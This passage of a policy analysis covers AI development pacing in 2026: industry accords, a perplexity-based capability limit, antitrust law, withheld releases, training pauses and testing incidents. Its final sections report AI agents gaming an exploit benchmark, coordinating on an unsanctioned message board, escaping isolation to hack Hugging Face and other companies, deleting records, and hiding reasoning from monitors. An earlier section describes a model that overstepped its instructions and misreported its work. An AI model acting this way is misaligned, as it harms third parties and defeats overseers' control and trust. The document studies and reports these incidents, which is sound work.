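The Accord resembles risk management at banks. It covers training and does not depend on what rivals do, so no signatory can cite another's behaviour as a reason to stop complying. But it does not limit release or development, so a company could train and sell a model of any ability as long as it had controls and someone audited them. The auditor would be the first outsider to discover a breach, and would report it to a committee of the company's own board. The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

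### A shared limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI came closer to a reciprocal development control in November. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a defined milestone. He urged speed because AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this a company proposal. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they called on other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*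 (2026).

The proposed yardstick, to be used alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors score lower. Unlike training compute, perplexity measures the result of training, so more efficient methods would not weaken the limit. Checking it also takes little compute, since running a model with 100 billion active parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly 80 minutes on one H100 at the rate used earlier. An inspector would need access to the model and text the developer had not used in training.

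Comparisons between companies are harder, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, and each gives the whole passage a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores differ:

exp(500 ÷ 250) ≈ 7.4

exp(500 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.2

Measuring the average per character would remove this difference, but other problems would remain. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which is secret, so rivals cannot train on it to improve their scores but also cannot check OpenAI's results.

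Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. On December 4 his colleague Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious for a hacking model, because a company that had reached the limit could stop improving the model's predictions and instead train it to break into systems, which would not show in its score. The limit would then shift effort from the part of training that is easiest to see from outside to the part that is hardest to police.

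Much would therefore depend on the other evaluations, which have the weaknesses of any test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. This would at least measure what Pachocki fears losing, though the companies would still need to agree on a test.

OpenAI justifies the proposal by saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, the same collective problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge. It has promised to publish its perplexity over time, which would help. But Diario TI points out that OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without these terms, the proposal is an offer to negotiate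 a commitment. OpenAI's earlier policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposed combining joint action by laboratories with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. The November essay gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants the law to decide.

| Text | Promise | Condition | Who could discover a breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
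| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Keep required safeguards | Lapses in part if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | OpenAI must announce any change | Public criticism |
| Anthropic's slowdown pledge, 2026 | Pause if the risk requires it | Anthropic believes it leads | Mainly staff and evaluators with inside access | Public criticism |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | None by any company | None | Nobody, since there is no promise to break | None |
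| Chief executives' statements, September | Slower progress and more outside evaluation | Partly joint action | Evaluators with inside access | Public criticism |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Four layers of controls and audits | None | Auditors, who report to the board | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 30 | Stay within shared limits until safeguards are sufficient | Other developers agree | No verifier named | None named |

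### The antitrust obstacle

A binding limit shared by AI developers would raise the same antitrust problem as the coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett propose. Under the Sherman Act, American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output as harshly as price-fixing.

A safety motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. AI companies could reply that they were restricting a hazardous product rather than competition, but this would be a considerable risk because private plaintiffs can claim triple damages.

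The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Courts are generally more tolerant of common technical standards, and weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared methods for testing and auditing, like those in the White House Accord, therefore carry fairly little legal risk. A common ceiling on capability is riskier, and a mutual promise to delay named products is riskier still. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that restricts them all, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover such petitions.

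Public promises that developers make separately can also carry some antitrust risk if they depend on a rival's response. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a conference call how the company would price its products if its only major competitor cooperated. The Commission treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude. A statement such as "we will withhold this model for as long as you withhold yours" has a similar form, although a regulator might well be more sympathetic to its purpose.

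Amodei asked in September for an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate on pacing. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before doing more to earn public confidence. Each position makes sense for different measures. OpenAI can write safety cases, admit auditors or slow its own training without anyone's permission. But the common limits it proposed two months later would require competitors to agree on what none of them may build, and an antitrust exemption is meant for that kind of agreement.

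Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests an agreement modelled on section 708 of the US Defense Production Act. This section allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Participants gain a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The Attorney General must first find that the purpose could not be achieved with less restriction of competition, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

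Hammond's consortium would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations, monitor internal use and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. It would provide the verifier and the consequences that OpenAI's proposal lacks, and government supervision would make it harder for the largest companies to use a delay against smaller ones. The antitrust exemption would have to cover agreements on release dates, where commercial and safety interests are hardest to separate, but not agreements on prices or customers. It would apply only to American law, so European competition authorities could still examine an agreement that kept models off the European market. Hammond would address China only after the American companies have solved the problem among themselves.

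## Cases of withheld releases and paused training

AI companies have each decided alone on most of the holds and pauses they have announced so far. In June 2026, the US government ordered one and requested another. None resulted from a binding agreement between developers. Outsiders can usually establish when a hold began and who kept access, but it is much harder to find out whether the hold prevented any harm.

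### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. Anyone could download a much smaller version. In May OpenAI began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time, and in November, nine months after the announcement, it published the full model.

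Other developers mostly did not follow OpenAI in holding models back. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry chose instead to test models and add safeguards before release. GPT-2 was also easy to rebuild. Two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original. For this reason, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good, though it might set a useful precedent.

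OpenAI ended the hold after the harms it feared did not appear, and The Decoder suggests that existing alternatives also influenced the decision. Because the fears turned out to be exaggerated, the case provides little evidence about whether a hold can protect anyone from a model that is actually dangerous. OpenAI was also publishing weights, so it could not reverse any stage of the release, whereas the companies in the 2026 cases kept the weights and could still change their minds.

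### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. In the model's system card, a report on its tests, Anthropic said it made this decision because of the large increase in capabilities. The main worry was hacking. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes how the model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let any attacker crash a machine remotely. The 1,000 runs that found it and several other bugs cost only $20,000 in computing.

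Mythos Preview was also far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits, which are code that attacks a system through a flaw. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic tested only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these exploits would not have let a website take over a visitor's computer.

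About 50 organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them with a similar model. They included Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, so at least one direct competitor of Anthropic could use the model while the public could not. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it added about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

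The hold ended after 63 days, on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and a restricted model, Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but Fable 5 is a model of the same class. The company had been using such models internally since February, about four months before the public could use one.

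About a month after Mythos Preview appeared, its developer's rival OpenAI made a limited move in the same direction by offering selected users GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused fewer requests for legitimate defensive work. According to Claw Times, which relayed a CNBC report, OpenAI did not intend the model to be a major step up from GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. OpenAI was therefore restricting a more permissive version of an existing model, and a company gives up much less by doing that than by withholding its best model.

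Anthropic ended the hold because it thought its safeguards had become good enough. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, and it set its filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic also continued restricted release alongside the public product. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it opened three levels of access for security professionals in October and moved the existing partners into one of them.

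### What defenders did with the time

By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Finding them was no longer the slow part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from that day, describes checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's figures for open-source software: it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6 percent. At the average rate of those first 45 days, patching the rest would take almost two years:

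(1,596 − 97) ÷ (97 ÷ 45) ≈ 695 days

This is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports were only days or weeks old, and security researchers commonly give a project 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. The count also leaves out repairs the partners made to their own software. Even so, Fable 5 came out 18 days later, probably before the owners of most affected open-source projects had finished their repairs.

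The security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme a fantastic public relations move and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He finds it odd that the figures show so many discoveries and so few patches, and objects that Anthropic will not release the details. Anthropic has a reason for secrecy, since a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but outsiders have to take the company's word for most of what withholding the model achieved.

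### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

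The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. A government can therefore shut down a hosted model within hours, at least when the company cooperates, but it may not be able to cut off only the people it is worried about.

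On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

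The order applied only to Anthropic, and rivals' models stayed on sale. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Every model the company tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, the government took away a product for almost three weeks while the particular ability that the jailbreak had exposed remained available in other models.

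The suspension ended because Anthropic trained a new filter and made commitments to the government. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Outsiders can partly check a company's filters, but a promise to warn officials is largely a private matter between the company and the government.

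### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment and does not publish them. They can therefore take effect without the notice and debate that normally precede a regulation.

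Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when the risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get an item is unacceptable. Neither provision mentions AI models. The second is aimed at a few countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

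It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, treated remote access to software as outside its export rules. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. For foreigners inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's replies, not its weights or code.

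The government's best answer may be that a foreign laboratory can get some of the technology by training a model on Fable 5's replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay objects that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The order sets a precedent for acting quickly, but it is a weak legal precedent, and the next company to receive such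 a letter may challenge it.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government was already discussing OpenAI's next model when it suspended Anthropic's. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a person familiar with the request said officials acted because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". Axios describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

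The preview began on June 26 with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI gave the names of customers to the government, which commented on them. OpenAI used the time to have outside testers carry out further attacks on its safeguards. It had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The flagship version, Sol, had not crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself.

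OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, after a 13-day preview. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fable 5, a rival model, had returned to the market on July 1, while GPT-5.6 was still in preview, and Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week the preview ended.

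The request had no binding legal basis. The executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for early government access, but the agencies had not finished designing it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company cooperated because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI had also seen from Anthropic's case two weeks earlier that the government might issue an order instead, which probably made the request easier to accept.

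Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) also report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that critics feared discrimination because companies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. The two June cases give this complaint some support. Officials thought the two companies' models were similarly capable, but one company lost a product it had already sold to the public, while the other negotiated a short delay.

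### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of the model's own behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the scope of its instructions and on telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness". A model that gives up at the first obstacle rarely exceeds its instructions, while one trained to persist may look for a way round them.

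Customers kept the models they already had, and the decision did not prevent OpenAI from using GPT-6.1 internally. OpenAI appears to have replaced the model instead of repairing and releasing it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by November, so the hold delayed a new Astra by two months at most. A company that updates its models this often loses fairly little by dropping one version, because most of the training behind it carries over to the next.

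Two days later, Google announced that it was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to prevent misuse by hackers. Its reason differed from OpenAI's, so it probably was not copying OpenAI. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP report, compares this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Google gave access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the US government an early look. Early testers used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information. Partners may not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

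Google wanted testers' feedback before releasing the model, and it set no date for ending the hold. But it published prices and said the release would start with paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, so it clearly intended to sell the model.

Commercial motives are hard to exclude here. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI and had cancelled another model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. By announcing Argon early, Google could show investors that it was catching up before it had to serve the model to the public. The safety reason may still be true, but outsiders saw much the same thing with Argon and Gemini 3.5 Pro, since neither went on general sale. They have only Google's explanation to distinguish a safety hold from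 an ordinary delay.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

The holds on Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 and Argon left the companies free to train stronger models. OpenAI also restricted its own training twice in late summer 2026. On August 18, eleven days after it said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, while other work continued.

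In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During those eleven days the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1, so it was restricting both release and development at the same time. The pause did not directly affect customers because it did not cover the models already on sale.

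According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, besides cutting off live internet access, OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures should make a future pause quicker to start. They also suggest that an eleven-day pause gives engineers enough time to repair a known fault in isolation or monitoring, but probably not to solve the general problem of making models behave as intended.

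Outsiders know the dates of this pause because OpenAI published them. A data centre may keep drawing power during a pause, since its chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments. No rival is known to have stopped training in response to either pause, and neither lasted long enough to put much pressure on rivals.

### Anthropic's hold, delay and waiting period

On November 30, Anthropic announced three restrictions in the second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable.

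Existing customers kept their models, and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and to set up tightly restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

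Amodei wrote that the restrictions meant "costly delays" to models both inside the company and on the market, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A newly public company had good reason to avoid announcing such delays, so the announcement is more credible than a promise about the distant future.

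OpenAI did not match these restrictions that day, but it published its proposal for shared limits, which would apply to future models once other developers agreed. Anthropic's release hold has no fixed end date, and the company itself will decide when its filters are good enough.

Outsiders can properly check only one of the three restrictions, the release hold. Even then, they could disagree somewhat over what counts as new, because the company could describe a substantially better model as an update to Fable. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic had a model ready to sell. If the next release was months away when the hold began, the hold would have no effect until then.

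Outsiders cannot confirm the training delay from public evidence. They would need to know that pretraining had not started and that Anthropic had planned to start it in November, and satellite images and electricity records would not help them establish either. The METR employees who work inside Anthropic might be able to check whether pretraining had started from records of the company's computing jobs, and whether it was planned for November from planning documents, if their access extends to both. If the claim were false, many employees would also have to keep quiet about it.

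The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because an evaluator would have to trace which model did which research. It is also less than a quarter of the 60 days that Amodei proposes as a legal minimum. The wait could still be useful as an experiment, because it would show how often employees want an exception and whether two weeks is long enough to find problems in a new model.

### How much time the delays buy

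Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay might set Anthropic back six weeks against its rivals, but it postpones the dangers by much less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later, about 5 to 7 percent of the 42 days.

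A six-week wait could plausibly produce a delay of only 3 days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use the improvements when the run starts, perhaps on more chips. Other companies are not waiting, so one of them may reach a dangerous capability first whatever Anthropic does. The estimate depends on a model of future AI progress, and nobody can check it against experience yet. It also measures only the postponement, so the wait could be worth far more than 3 days if the extra security stops a thief from stealing the next model.

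| Measure | Start | Length | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 hold | February 2019 | 9 months | Use of smaller public versions | Little sign of misuse; similar models elsewhere |
| Mythos Preview hold | April 7, 2026 | 63 days | Internal use; access for about 50, later 200, organisations | Release of Fable 5 with stronger safeguards |
| US suspension of Fable 5 | June 12 | 19 days | Use of Anthropic's older models | New filter and promises to the government |
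| GPT-5.6 preview | June 26 | 13 days | Access for approved partners, at first 20 | Changes agreed with the government |
| OpenAI's first pause | August 2026 | 2 weeks | Training outside the paused work | Planned end |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 20 | 11 days | Use of released models | Training resumed under stricter isolation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra hold | September 28 | Up to 2 months before a successor | Use of older models | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra |
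| Gemini 4 Argon hold | September 30 | No end date announced | Access for vetted security experts and the US government | No condition beyond testers' feedback |
| Anthropic's release hold | November 30 | Until filters improve | Use of existing models | Anthropic's own judgment |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November | At least 6 weeks | Smaller-scale research | Planned start in January |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Each new frontier model | 14 days | Safety research | Automatic |

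The completed holds of 2026 lasted from two weeks to about two months, so developers can withhold a valuable model for that long, and probably somewhat longer, without losing their place in the market. No company has yet kept its best model from the public for a year while a rival sold an equal one, which would be a much harder test of the reciprocal commitments that game theory describes. The companies also chose these holds when the sacrifice seemed bearable, so the record may make long restraint look easier than it is.

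Amodei estimates that American models generally lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, and these holds were also shorter than that. Outsiders therefore had little time to publish an equal model and make waiting pointless, as they did with GPT-2. Later tests of open-weight models give a better idea of how long outsiders take to match a withheld model.

None of these episodes shows how much harm the delay prevented. If no criminal used Mythos-level hacking against a hospital in April or May, the hold may have prevented an attack, or perhaps nobody would have tried one. The closest available measure is the number of flaws that defenders repaired, but attackers might never have found many of them. A better study would compare attacks on software that Glasswing partners had scanned with attacks on similar unscanned software, before and after models of this class became public. However, Anthropic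 picked the partners whose software mattered most, so they were not a random group.

### The debate over never releasing some models

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now want to go beyond delaying releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their products and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Proposals include reserving future frontier models for internal use and stopping the training of new ones.

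The employees' reasons mostly concern control. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests, including by getting round safety rules when this earns a higher score. Researchers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading version. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to trick them, which would defeat many of today's safety methods. Others at the companies think these problems can be solved.

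A permanent ban on release would not stop a model from deceiving its monitors inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar objection to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Stopping training, as some employees have proposed, would better address the problem they identified, though it would cost the companies much more.

Some insiders favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products made with them. A customer might buy a mathematical proof or a drug design, for example, without being able to give the model instructions. This would reduce misuse and still bring in revenue. It would also leave the most powerful models with a few companies, and a company that earned less from selling access would have more reason to use its best model for research on the next one.

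Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold back even when this is expensive. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that AI cannot be built safely, but Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he sees no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that point. Amodei wrote in the November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

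## Incidents and risks before release

Release controls take effect when someone outside the company is about to get a model, but the model can do harm before then. In 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers during tests run by the models' developers. An unreleased model can also do harm that the public never sees if a thief copies its weights or its developer uses it to speed up AI research.

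### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its employees used. GPT-5.6 Sol was also used. It went on general sale on July 9, in the middle of these events, but the copies in the test lacked the safeguards that customers' copies have.

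In the test, ExploitGym, a model must attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve secret data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

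OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to persist, and messages that drew other agents in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour, since agents that got round a restriction to finish a task sometimes earned a good score. Such probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

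The agents were trying to cheat, but probably not mainly by stealing answers, as The Decoder reported in July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked another company to get round this check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built.

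OpenAI had several warnings. Agents in training began leaving one another notes in May, and around May 26 an internal team saw some of them using the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were using the internet again the next day.

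Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until July 20, after another alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face also reacted more slowly than it wanted to. The attack began on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a new alert system that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

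There is good outside evidence of what the agents did, but little of how OpenAI responded. Three investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the later attack on its systems, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

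### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three break-ins found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August and disclosed it on September 9. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

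| Model | Status | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Unreleased version | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's details | The model used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | On sale by the time of disclosure | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; took user data and deleted records | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
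| Internal research model | Never released | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into outside systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Available to selected organisations from June 9 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |

All four incidents happened during hacking exercises of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned because the models had recklessly pursued the task and explained away signs that their targets were real.

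Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Anthropic showed copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run individually, and they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. The research model behaved better, but it may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

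Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. It found the January incident after about seven months and the earliest of the others after about three. When it reported the first three, the two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. Perhaps nobody would have looked for these incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed one in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own July tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

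### Which controls would have prevented the break-ins

A ban on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or any of Anthropic's four incidents. Some of the models were on sale or later reached customers, but every attack came from a copy that was being tested. The British cases are a partial exception, since a ban strict enough to exclude outside testers would have prevented them, but it would also have ended one of the few independent checks on these models.

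Release rules can lead to more tests of this kind. A rule based on a capability threshold requires someone to measure how well a model can hack, and testers usually switch off its safeguards to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic say they run such evaluations partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

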